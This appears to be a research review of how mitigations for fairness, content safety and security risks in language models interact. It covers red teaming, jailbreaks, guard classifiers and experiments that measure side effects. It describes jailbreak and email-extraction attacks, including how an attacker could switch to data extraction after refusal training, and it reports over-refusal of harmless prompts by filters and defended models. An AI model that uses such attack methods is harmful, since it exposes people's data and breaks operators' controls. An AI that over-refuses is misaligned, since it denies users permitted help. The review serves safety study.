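# When fairness, content safety and security findings conflict in one AI model assessment

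## What are fairness, content safety and security findings, and how can they conflict?

An AI model can treat groups of people unequally, produce harmful content or be vulnerable to attacks, and fixing one of these failures can worsen another. For example, a stricter safety filter stops more attacks but may also block more harmless messages from one group of users than from others.

Separate studies have measured the two halves of that example. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compared three filters that screen what users send to a model. Llama Guard, made by Meta, rejected the most attacks, but it also wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), while the other two filters wrongly rejected three and one. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) examined which users such errors affect. It used a language model to rewrite requests to an image generator in five English dialects. One open-source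 filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The filter was in effect stricter on speakers of African American English, since it also caught 88% of the harmful requests in that dialect and only 72% in the standard version.

The pattern has exceptions. The filter flagged harmless requests less often in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation filter hardly ever flagged harmless requests in any dialect, but it missed more harmful ones in most dialects than in standard English. No native speakers checked the rewritten requests.

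Many content filters give each message a score, and the operator picks a cut-off above which the system blocks it. As *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) points out, lowering the cut-off lets less harmful content through but blocks more harmless content. The choice of cut-off also determines how much any bias in the scores affects users. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gives an example in which an older toxicity model scored a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman at 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man at 0.90. With the cut-off at 0.70, the system flags only the sentence about the Muslim man, while at 0.60 it flags both.

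But raw gaps between groups can overstate the problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one model wrongly marked 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When the comparison used matched sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

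### What a red team assessment delivers

Many findings about AI models come from red teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy, the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security experts then borrowed it for staged break-ins. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and notes that AI developers have broadened the term further. An AI red team may still test a system's security, but it also tries to provoke hateful, pornographic or biased answers before ordinary users encounter them.

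A 2023 US presidential order, since rescinded, defined red teaming broadly, counting "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws a red team should look for. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, criticise this definition as too vague to regulate with. In most exercises, according to Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can reduce that behaviour and test later models.

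The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that testers write a results report listing the scenarios they tried. For each successful attack, the report should include the inputs and responses, why the testers judged it a success, and whether the operator noticed. The system's managers then use it to write a final report that estimates how likely a real attack is and how much it would harm the business. Next comes an improvement plan that ranks the fixes by urgency and risk. The institute advises testing again after the fixes if necessary.

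A finding is a documented failure, with the evidence for it and a judgement of how serious it is. The evidence often has to be a rate, because a language model may respond differently to the same input on different tries. For attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. For filters and refusals, it is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the system blocks.

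### Three kinds of finding and where they come from

A fairness finding is evidence that a model treats or depicts groups of people unequally without justification. For example, *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models gave speakers of African American English lower employability scores than speakers of Standard American English, although the content was identical. The reasoning comes from discrimination research, which varies only group membership and checks whether the outcome changes. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology and found a similar interest in auditing at its start. Before the first popular chatbots, a central question was whether anyone could audit a model's decisions. By 2024, researchers at the workshop were treating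 fairness as one goal that could conflict with others.

The results of such audits depend heavily on how the tester signals the group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt named their race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. A test that named the group would have missed the bias. The words "without justification" are also open to dispute. The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts that some bias is unavoidable and asks developers to judge whether it is allowable, so a fairness finding always involves a value judgement as well as a measurement.

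A content safety finding is evidence that a model produces harmful content or helps with harmful acts, for example by writing hate speech on request or giving instructions for a biological weapon. This kind of assessment grew out of content moderation, the work of deciding what may stay up on social media. Gillespie and colleagues find the categories in the two fields strikingly similar: graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. They also argue that AI companies that define harm internally could repeat a mistake made by platforms that first relied on their own employees to spot harm. Those platforms underestimated what women and racial and sexual minorities faced. If AI companies do the same, their content safety programmes will have a fairness problem from the start.

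A security finding is evidence that an attacker can make a system break its rules, leak data or stop working. For example, someone might get a shop's chatbot to reveal other customers' credit card numbers. Such findings come from computer security, a field defined by its focus on adversaries. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes security as preventing an AI system's behaviour from being "unintentionally altered or stopped by unauthorized manipulations".

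One event can support both a content safety finding and a security finding. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model break its safety rules. If a jailbreak gets a model to write instructions for a crime, the instructions are a content safety finding and the broken control is a security finding. The two need different repairs, since a developer might remove the dangerous knowledge and leave the control as weak as before. Inconsistent use of the word "attack" makes the overlap harder to see. Singh and colleagues observe that practitioners sometimes use it for malicious acts and sometimes for any stress test, including tests for bias or factual errors. Readers who see an attack success rate therefore have to check whether it counts attempts to get around a control or plain harmful requests.

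This report counts the leakage of private data under attack as a security finding. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists privacy and security as separate principles, and many privacy breaches involve no attacker, such as a company collecting data it has no right to. But preventing attackers from using a system to obtain what its operator meant to withhold is ordinary computer security work, and Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) gives access to someone's private information as an example of a clear red team result. Leakage is also where the largest experiments on conflicts come closest to security, because they measure privacy beside safety and fairness. However, some of their privacy tests measure only whether a model shares people's views about privacy, or how well it can still predict a memorised text, and neither is the same as an attacker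 obtaining the data.

### The usual mitigations

A mitigation is any change meant to reduce a risk; many papers call it a defense. The earliest is data filtering, in which developers remove unwanted text from the training data before training, using lists of forbidden words or a classifier that scores each passage. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. One was just a list of sexual terms, which removes any text containing a listed term regardless of context, including sex education.

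Other mitigations change the model itself. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests, commonly using human preferences. People compare answers, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and the main model learns to give answers that score well. Errors in the reward model can carry over to the main model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. In adversarial training, developers train the model on hostile or slightly distorted inputs so that its refusals hold up better against real attacks.

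Debiasing means changing a model's data, training, weights or prompts to reduce unequal treatment of groups, for example by training it further on instructions balanced by gender. Unlearning is training that removes chosen knowledge or behaviour, such as a person's private details or how to make a weapon. The name of a technique is not enough to tell what it is used for, though. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one form of unlearning to reduce stereotypes and two others to remove private data. Other developers use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge.

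A guard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, without changing the model it protects. Developers define "unsafe" differently. Llama Guard uses fourteen risk categories based on Meta's usage policy, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has an extra label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context. Stranisci and colleagues found only modest agreement between the two on the same sentences.

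Most of these measures can go too far and cause over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) takes a standard example from a public test set: "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A filter that reacts to the word "bomb" will block this question from a student worried about an exam.

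Over-refusal matters for all three kinds of finding. In content safety, measuring it helps show whether a good result is meaningful, because a model that refuses everything never produces harmful content. It becomes a fairness issue when the model over-refuses one group more than others, as in the dialect tests. In security, it is an ongoing side effect of stopping attacks, and it can also become a weakness, since an attacker who can trigger refusals could stop the system from doing its job.

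### Four situations that people call a conflict

People use the word "conflict" for four different situations. In two of them, mitigating one risk increases another, and what follows is mainly about those two.

The simpler of these arises when a mitigation lowers the risk it targets and raises a different one. Meng and colleagues, in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, test for it by giving a model M a score r for each kind of risk, applying the mitigation to get a new model M′, and scoring again. If the mitigation targets risk t, a conflict with some other risk j means

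r_t(M′) < r_t(M) and r_j(M′) > r_j(M).

If both scores fall, the result is a synergy. The researchers compare the scores before and after with a statistical test to guard against chance, and label unclear cases inconclusive. They describe how an attacker could exploit safety training that makes a model refuse to give harmful instructions but leaves its private data easier to extract. The attacker would stop asking for the instructions and try to extract the data instead.

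A later mitigation can also undo an earlier one. This happens because developers keep repairing models after release. A company may have trained its model to refuse harmful requests and then receive a demand to delete someone's data. Meng and colleagues, in *Defenses at Odds*, measure the damage across three versions: the original model M₀, the model after the first mitigation M₁, and the model after the second M₂. With S as the score for the risk that the first mitigation addressed, they define a relative regression rate:

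RRR = [S(M₂) − S(M₁)] / [S(M₀) − S(M₁)].

The denominator is how much the first mitigation reduced the risk, and the numerator is how much the second raised it again. A value of 1 means the risk has returned to its original level, and a negative value means it has fallen further. In one run on a small Llama model, refusal training reduced the rate of harmful responses to a set of high-risk prompts to 46.7%, and unlearning private data then raised it to 51.0%. The regression rate was 0.228, so unlearning reversed a little under a quarter of the earlier gain, and the model was still safer than the original. Comparing only the original and final versions would have shown the improvement but not this loss.

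The other two situations can arise without a mitigation making anything worse. In one, two metrics reward opposite behaviour. One measure in *One Risk Down, Another Up* counts a fairness failure whenever a model does not refuse a question built on a stereotype, while another counts a failure whenever it refuses a harmless question. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second, and a model that answers everything gets the reverse. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of question would do well on both measures. An assessor who sees these scores move in opposite directions should read the responses before concluding that fairness and usefulness conflict, because the model may have started refusing more questions of both kinds.

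Finally, two repairs can compete for the same engineering time. A team with one month may have to choose between retraining a filter that penalises a dialect and closing a data leak. Doing one delays the other without making it worse, and a second month would let the team do both. More time might not resolve the conflict when unlearning weakens a model's refusal training.

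## How often does fixing one kind of finding worsen another?

In the two largest experiments on language models, mitigating one risk made another worse in 40% to 50% of comparisons. It reduced the other risk in many others, and many of the increases were slight. Both experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards.

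The idea that protecting against one risk can raise another is older than today's chatbots. *SoK* (2023), a survey of defenses across machine learning, collected evidence for it and identified combinations that nobody had yet measured. Both large experiments on language models come from one group at Shandong University in China. Other teams' studies are smaller and do not always agree with that group's results.

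### What one mitigation does to other risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called CrossRiskEval in *From Defender to Devil?*. They later expanded the study from 14 to 32 mitigated models and renamed it *One Risk Down, Another Up*. The team made 18 of the 32 by applying six mitigations to each of three small models, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. Two of the mitigations were for content safety, two for fairness and two for privacy. Other researchers had already released the remaining 14 models, so the results don't rest entirely on the team's own versions, which might have been faulty.

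The team scored every model on nine measures before and after the mitigation. A higher score always means more risk.

- Content safety: how often the model goes along with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how offensive its text is.
- Fairness: how often it fails to recognise stereotypes, how often it agrees with them, and how often it answers questions built on them instead of refusing.
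- Privacy: how far its judgements about privacy differ from people's, how often it answers direct requests for private information, and how often an attacker can extract real email addresses from it.

Meng and colleagues express each change as a percentage of the starting score and call it the relative change rate:

RCR = (P_after − P_before) / max(P_before, 0.001) × 100%

Here P is the average score over five runs. The runs differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A number called the seed fixes those random choices. The floor of 0.001 prevents division by zero.

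To check that a change is more than chance, the team pairs each run before the mitigation with the run after it that used the same seed. This gives five differences, and a paired t-test compares their average with their spread:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √5)

With five pairs, a change is significant at the usual 5% level if t is above about 2.8 or below about −2.8. Only significant changes count as conflicts or synergies.

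Percentages of small numbers can mislead. One debiased Mistral model went from answering no direct requests for private information to answering 2.9% of them, which the formula turns into a rise of 2,900%. The team therefore left a comparison out of its totals if the starting score was 0.05 or less and the change was smaller than 0.05. That removed 26 of 192 comparisons and left 166. (For the released models the paper gives both 73 and 69 as the number left, but only 69 fits this total.)

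Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change, of which 83 were conflicts and 45 were synergies. Of the 32 models, 29 had at least one conflict. The team's own models had 42 conflicts and 37 synergies, while the released models had 41 conflicts and only 8 synergies. The released models varied in size, starting model and training settings, so it is hard to say why they did worse.

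These totals are slightly unreliable. The team did not apply its exclusion rule evenly. Judging by the published scores, it should have excluded four of the significant results in its own models, three synergies and one conflict. That would leave 41 conflicts and 34 synergies, which is only a small change. The t-test is also less reliable for the released models, because many of them got the same score to three decimal places in all five runs, and when there is almost no spread, even a small difference counts as significant. For example, a rise from 45.3% to 47.2% in one model's failures to recognise stereotypes counts as a conflict. More seriously, the five runs repeat only the answering and not the training, so they cannot show whether training the same mitigation again would have the same side effects.

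The results depend heavily on which risk the mitigation targets. The table covers the 18 models that the team made itself.

| Mitigation for | Effect on | Comparisons | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Content safety | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | Privacy | 17 | 14 | 2 |
| Content safety | Fairness | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Content safety | Privacy | 17 | 7 | 9 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 15 | 5 | 6 |
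| Privacy | Content safety | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Debiasing stands out for its effect on privacy. It made attacks that extract email addresses, the privacy measure closest to a security finding, 12% to 22% more successful in four of the six models and less successful in one. In all four released models with debiasing, extraction rose by 18% to 40%.

For content safety, there were 8 conflicts and 6 synergies after debiasing. In each of the six debiased models, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones moved in opposite directions. Each model therefore added one conflict and one synergy, possibly from a single change in how readily it refused. The other two conflicts are rises of 5% and 6% in offensive language. Compliance with harmful requests fell by only 3% to 6% in three of the models but rose by 7%, 10% and 56% in the other three.

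The released models with debiasing did worse here too. All four complied with more harmful requests than before (by 29% to 62%) and also refused more harmless ones. An overall change in how readily the models refuse cannot explain both increases, because it would have raised one rate and lowered the other.

In the other direction, safety mitigations seemed to help fairness, with 8 synergies and only 2 conflicts. In six of the eight synergies, the model agreed with stereotypes less often, but this did not hold for all the released models. Safe Unlearning, one of the safety mitigations, trains a model on a small set of harmful questions so that it stops answering them. It reduced agreement with stereotypes by 17%, 54% and 60% in the team's own three models, but agreement rose by 57% and 155.5% in two released models with the same treatment.

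The effects of privacy mitigations were just as variable. One unlearning method increased compliance with harmful requests by 35% on the smallest Llama model, but reduced it by 12% on the larger Llama and by 16% on Gemma. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a side effect measured on one model applies to another.

The fairness measure for stereotyped questions rewards every refusal and penalises every answer, even one that argues against the stereotype. Refusal training therefore improves the score automatically, whether or not the model treats groups more equally. This did not produce the eight fairness synergies, because the three small models already refused about 98% or more of those questions and the exclusion rule removed the comparisons. The measure of direct requests for private information works in the same way, and it accounts for four of the nine synergies between safety mitigations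 and privacy.

Tests that use only direct requests can also miss a growing privacy leak. A released version of Mistral with Safe Unlearning refused every direct request for private information, just as the original model had. But when the team tried to extract real email addresses from the Enron collection, a public set of company emails, the success rate was 54.1%, up from 33.8% for the original model, a relative increase of 60.1%. After Safe Unlearning, the smallest Llama model answered fewer direct requests, but extraction rose by 13%. A model can guess some of these addresses from a person's name, so part of the increase may come from the model being more likely to answer rather than from better recall.

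### Is it the mitigation, or just more training?

Further training for any purpose can change how a model behaves. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), models trained on ordinary coding examples became less safe overall and more biased on one of two measures. So a risk that rises after debiasing might have risen after any retraining.

Meng and colleagues checked this in four cases where a mitigation had increased another risk. They trained the same starting models on school mathematics problems instead, using the same number and size of training steps.

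| Starting model and mitigation | Risk affected | Change after mitigation | Change after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, unlearning | Compliance with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama 1B, debiasing | Judgements about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 8B, debiasing | Judgements about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2B, debiasing | Compliance with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

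In two cases the mathematics training reduced the risk that the mitigation had raised. In the other two it raised the risk by about a third as much as the mitigation had. Retraining alone therefore does not fully explain any of the four increases, although it may explain part of two. The team picked these cases because the risk had gone up, so they may not be typical of all 83 conflicts.

General damage to the models is also an unlikely explanation. None of the 18 models the team made lost more than 2.4 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

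### What a second mitigation does to the first

In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues applied mitigations in pairs, one after the other, and measured the results with a second set of tests, ConflictEval. They used six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families (Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen), and six mitigations, again two for each risk. On every model, they followed each mitigation with each of the four that target a different risk, which makes 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all.

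ConflictEval scores each risk separately. The content safety score is the share of 404 harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The fairness score is how far the model's preference between stereotyped sentences and their opposites departs from an even split. For privacy, the team first taught each model facts about invented authors, and the score is how well the model can still predict those facts after unlearning.

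In the earlier example of the small Llama model, unlearning private data after refusal training gave a relative regression rate (the share of the first gain that is lost) of 0.228. The share of harmful answers before either mitigation was 0.6535, so the full calculation is:

RRR = (0.5095 − 0.4670) / (0.6535 − 0.4670) = 0.0425 / 0.1865 ≈ 0.228

The loss is about 17 more harmful answers to the 404 requests. But the unlearning itself worked well, cutting the privacy score from 0.7012 to 0.0562.

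The opposite order, with unlearning first and refusal training second, worked much better on this model. The share of harmful answers ended at 0.2591 and the privacy score at 0.0729, so the model was far safer and had forgotten almost as much. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also concludes that the sequence of earlier training stages strongly affects what unlearning achieves.

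In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second mitigation reduced its own target risk but the first risk rose again. In 81 pairs the first risk fell further, and in six it did not change. These conflicts occurred in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with debiasing, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety mitigation and 9 of the 48 that began with unlearning private data.

In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the second mitigation reversed less than 5% of the earlier gain. It reversed more than half of the gain in ten conflicts and never reversed all of it.

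Debiasing a model after refusal training sometimes made it less safe and sometimes made it safer. On the small Gemma model, one debiasing method reversed 80% of the safety gain from refusal training. On the larger Qwen model, another method applied after the same refusal training cut harmful answers from 55% to 19%, a bigger improvement than the refusal training itself had made.

Adversarial training for safety, applied after debiasing, reversed 19% to 72% of the fairness gain in all twelve runs. It also accounts for seven of the ten cases in which more than half the gain disappeared. This combination's largest loss was on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where debiasing had cut the stereotype score from 0.342 to 0.093 and adversarial training raised it again to 0.273. Refusal training based on pairs of better and worse answers did much less harm to fairness. Applied after the same debiasing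 methods, it raised the stereotype score in five of twelve runs and lowered it in seven.

This difference may arise because heavier training disturbs earlier work, whatever its aim. The adversarial training used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, 200 times that of the refusal training, and it passed over its data five times instead of twice. But the same adversarial training reversed at most about 5% of the gain from unlearning private data, though forgotten facts may be harder to restore than stereotypes. Running equally heavy training on harmless material would help show whether the heaviness of the training or its aim is responsible.

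The team trained each of the 144 pairs only once. If they trained the pairs again, some of the 57 conflicts might disappear and new ones might appear. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this and present their counts as a description of these runs, not as an estimate of how often the same pairs would conflict. The smallest conflicts are the most doubtful. The twelve reversals out of twelve for adversarial training are much harder to attribute to chance.

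### Filters, larger models and other teams

Neither experiment included system-level filters, such as guard classifiers. A filter cannot undo earlier training, but it can block messages it should allow. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 jailbreak defenses, including Llama Guard as a filter on the model's answers, on six small models. The most effective defense makes the model examine a request before answering. With it, Gemma accepted none of the unsafe requests, down from 11%, but refused more than half of a set of harmless questions with sensitive wording.

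Llama Guard changed the acceptance rate by no more than four percentage points on any of the six models. The rate rose by about two points on two of them. A filter that only blocks answers should not raise the rate, so differences of that size are probably noise. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal, accuracy and running costs, but not fairness or data leakage, so their study cannot show how often filters cause conflicts between the three kinds of finding.

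*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication on larger models. Si and colleagues applied eight methods that need no retraining to four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding safety instructions or examples to the prompt tended to reduce unsafe answers but could also increase bias and over-refusal. The newer and larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, seemed less prone to this. That is mildly encouraging, but changing a prompt is a much lighter intervention than the retraining in CrossRiskEval and ConflictEval. Tests on larger models are also scarce. Only about half of the 27 papers on such methods that Si and colleagues reviewed included a model of 12 billion parameters or more.

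Other teams have found that safety training can make models more biased. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on people's preferences between answers, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% on average. The models also became 12% more likely to reveal information that a user had told them to keep private, while offensive language hardly changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the training made the models more inclined to agree with whatever users say. However, their bias score is the share of "yes" answers to stereotyped statements, so a model that gives vague answers before training will look unbiased. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) also found that a form of training that rewards helpfulness while limiting harm often made responses markedly more biased.

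The type of training data may explain the disagreement. Training that mainly rewards refusals gives a model fewer chances to endorse a stereotype, while training that also rewards helpfulness may teach it to go along with one. None of these studies varied the data mix while holding everything else constant, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Experiments with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity towards or away from a trait, also found side effects that are hard to predict. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering three models of up to 14 billion parameters during training to prevent made-up facts sharply reduced the success of attacks on all three. Steering them to prevent flattery had only small effects on safety. In every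 model, at least one safety benchmark improved while another worsened, so testing on only one could have suggested either a conflict or a synergy.

*aiXamine* (2026), which covers more than 120 models, also concludes that progress on one risk can undermine progress on another. Measuring how often a particular fix does this requires comparing the model immediately before and after the fix. Companies rarely release the earlier version of their leading systems, so for now they are best placed to repeat these experiments at full scale.

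## Why does a fix for one finding change another, and can training prevent it?

A fix for one finding can change another because the two risks partly depend on the same internal parts of the model. Training that adjusts those parts to reduce one risk can raise or lower the other. Two training methods have reduced or removed these harmful side effects in small models, but researchers have tried one on only five selected cases and the other on six.

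There are four main explanations, supported by different kinds of evidence. The CrossRiskEval and ConflictEval studies each offer one and test part of it by changing a model's internal activity and measuring the effect. An older explanation, that conflicts come from overfitting and memorisation, rests mostly on correlations in published experiments. The fourth, that fairness, privacy and robustness have incompatible requirements, is mainly a theoretical argument.

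### Neurons that affect two risks in opposite ways

A language model processes text in layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons. For any text, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, that influences the model's next word. Some neurons may make one risk more likely and another less likely. Training that raises or lowers such a neuron's activation would then improve one finding and worsen the other.

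Meng and colleagues looked for these neurons in seven CrossRiskEval cases: four clear conflicts, one very slight conflict and two synergies. They proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a word that signals each risk. For compliance with harmful requests it is "Sure", and for judgements about privacy it is "Yes". The probability that the model gives this word stands in for the risk.
2. Rank the neurons of the original model by how much each contributes to that probability across 200 prompts, and keep the top of the list. The cut-off is the point where adding more neurons hardly strengthens the effect, which left between 0.3% and 2.2% of the neurons.
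3. Take the neurons that are on the lists for both risks. Raise and lower each one's activation and record what happens to both probabilities.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the list for debiasing had 656 neurons and the list for judgements about privacy had 787, with 132 neurons on both. Raising the activation of 52 of the shared neurons made one risk more likely and the other less likely. Raising the activation of another 58 moved both risks in the same direction, and the remaining 22 had no clear pattern.

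So neurons with opposite effects exist, but the mitigation might still have worked through other parts of the model. To check, the team ran the mitigated model and put the activations of these neurons back to their values in the original model. With P as the probability of the signal word, the share of the increase that this reverses is:

recovery = (P_mitigated − P_restored) / (P_mitigated − P_original)

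For example, unlearning private data had made the same Llama model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the probability of "Sure" had risen from 0.2377 to 0.3085. Restoring 83 neurons brought it down to 0.2414:

recovery = (0.3085 − 0.2414) / (0.3085 − 0.2377) = 0.0671 / 0.0708 ≈ 95%

Across the five conflicts, recovery ranged from 21.5% to 95%. The team also restored 200 random sets of neurons per case, matched for number, layer and typical activation. In the conflicts, these had almost no effect, with average recoveries between −3.5% and 3.5%. In the two synergies, the team restored the neurons that move both risks in the same direction, which reversed 27.5% and 37.7% of the improvement. The 27.5% reversal was not significantly larger than that from restoring random neurons.

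This test is causal because it changes only the chosen activations and compares the result with random controls. However, it tests what drives the signal word, which is not quite the same as the risk. In the Gemma model, debiasing raised the probability of "Yes" from 4% to 38%, while the benchmark score for privacy judgements rose only from 0.319 to 0.377. Some of these neurons may simply control how readily the model says yes.

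The five conflicts are also not fully independent. Two of them involve fairness and privacy in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and have identical neuron counts at every step, so they probably rely on the same 82 neurons.

### Later training that reverses an earlier change

ConflictEval applied mitigations one after the other, so the question is why a second mitigation sometimes weakens the first. Meng and colleagues examined 11 of their 144 pairs and found that the earlier protection had weakened in eight.

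They worked with whole layers instead of single neurons. The activations in a layer form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The team estimated a "risk direction" in this space as the difference between two average points. For content safety it is:

d = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The fairness comparison is between stereotyped sentences and their opposites, and the privacy comparison is between the original answers about the invented authors and altered versions of those answers.

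A difference between averages may have nothing to do with how the model behaves, so the team pushed the original model's activations slightly along each direction and kept only the layers where this raised the risk, again measured by word probabilities. The team then ran a restoration test, undoing only the part of the mitigation's change that lay along the risk direction in a mitigated model. If the risk rose again, the mitigation must have relied partly on that change. The team used separate examples to find the directions, choose the layers and make the final measurements, which reduces the danger of tuning the method to its own test.

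The last step compares the two mitigations. For each test example, a is how far the first mitigation moved the model along the risk direction, and b is how far the second one moved it. The compatibility score is:

compatibility = Σ(a × b) / Σ(a²)

A score of −1 means that, on average, the second mitigation moved the model back as far as the first had moved it. A positive score means that the second mitigation moved the model further in the same direction.

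Scores were negative for all eight pairs in which protection had weakened and positive for the other three. Order also mattered for one pair in the small Llama model, which combined refusal training with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activity on the content it should forget. When RMU came second, the score was −1.687 and the model lost 31% of its safety gain. In the reverse order, the score was 0.389 and the earlier privacy protection became slightly stronger.

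However, the score doesn't reliably show how much protection the model loses. Unlearning removed 70% of the small Gemma model's safety gain with a score of only −0.05, while adversarial training removed just 4.5% of the larger Qwen model's privacy gain with a score of −1.32.

The restoration step causally tests what each mitigation relies on, but the link between pushing back and losing protection is only a correlation across 11 selected pairs. If the signs were unrelated to the outcomes, they would match perfectly with a probability of 1 in 165. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, but several share a model and a mitigation.

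The two explanations may describe the same thing at different scales, because a direction is a weighted mixture of many neurons. Neither study tested whether the neurons with opposite effects make up the risk directions.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Most earlier work on conflicts concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *SoK* puts forward the conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie the conflicts in that work. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record and compares training with and without it:

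memorisation = P(correct label, record included) − P(correct label, record left out)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it was in the training data.

The survey lists factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the model and of the training set. The clearest is how far the training records are from the decision boundary, the line where the classifier's answer changes. Adversarial training pushes this boundary away from most records, so that a small distortion of the input no longer changes the answer. Fairness constraints can leave some records from minority groups closer to the boundary, because the model may memorise them in order to treat groups more equally. Fixing a fairness finding would then lead to two security findings, because smaller distortions are enough to fool the model and an attacker can more easily work out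 whether a person's record was in the training data.

*SoK* uses the factors to predict how a mitigation will affect a risk. For each factor, an assessor asks whether the mitigation raises or lowers it, and whether the risk rises or falls as the factor increases. If the two directions match, the assessor predicts a higher risk from that factor, and otherwise a lower one.

The factors often give conflicting predictions. According to the studies that *SoK* surveys, adversarial training makes it easier to find out whose data a model was trained on. Yet of the six factors in its tables that link adversarial training to this risk, four predict a lower risk and two a higher one. *SoK* advises giving more weight to the factors that an attack exploits directly, which can correct the prediction in this case. But choosing those factors takes expert judgement, and someone who already knows the result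 can usually find a factor that fits it.

Predictions made in advance are therefore better evidence. *SoK* tested two, chosen because the code was already available. Both tests used census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

A fairness constraint was predicted to make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output, at least when the model uses few attributes. With ten attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the constraint made no significant difference to the reconstruction error.

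*SoK*'s other prediction was that publishing a model's explanations would reveal the make-up of its training data. Explanations show how much each attribute influenced a decision, and can help auditors find bias. In a test, an attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right up to 81% of the time with 15 attributes, but only 50% to 60% of the time with 35. Larger models revealed more about their training data.

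Both predictions held, but two tests on one dataset provide little support for such a broad framework. *SoK* describes its findings as correlations and leaves causes to future work.

Memorisation also explains only part of what happens in language models. Debiasing often made real email addresses easier to extract, although debiasing data would not be expected to contain them. The model must have learned the addresses earlier, so a change in its internal activity probably explains the effect better than new memorisation does.

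### Do the goals make incompatible demands?

Another explanation locates the problem in the goals themselves. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under a different change, a property they call invariance:

- Fairness requires it to stay the same when a person's group changes. For example, a recommendation letter should not differ in substance when "he" becomes "she" in the request.
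- Privacy requires it to stay the same when developers add or remove one person's record from the training data.
- Robustness requires it to stay the same when conditions change, such as when the model serves a different population.

Robustness here means coping with new conditions and not resisting attackers, so the argument applies to security findings mainly through privacy.

Fairness, content safety and security demands can be compatible. A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies all three, but it is useless. The difficulty starts when the model must also be accurate, because any informative pattern can improve accuracy, including patterns linked to a person's group. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites supporting theoretical work, which shows that a classifier with two possible answers cannot be private, fair and highly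 accurate at once.

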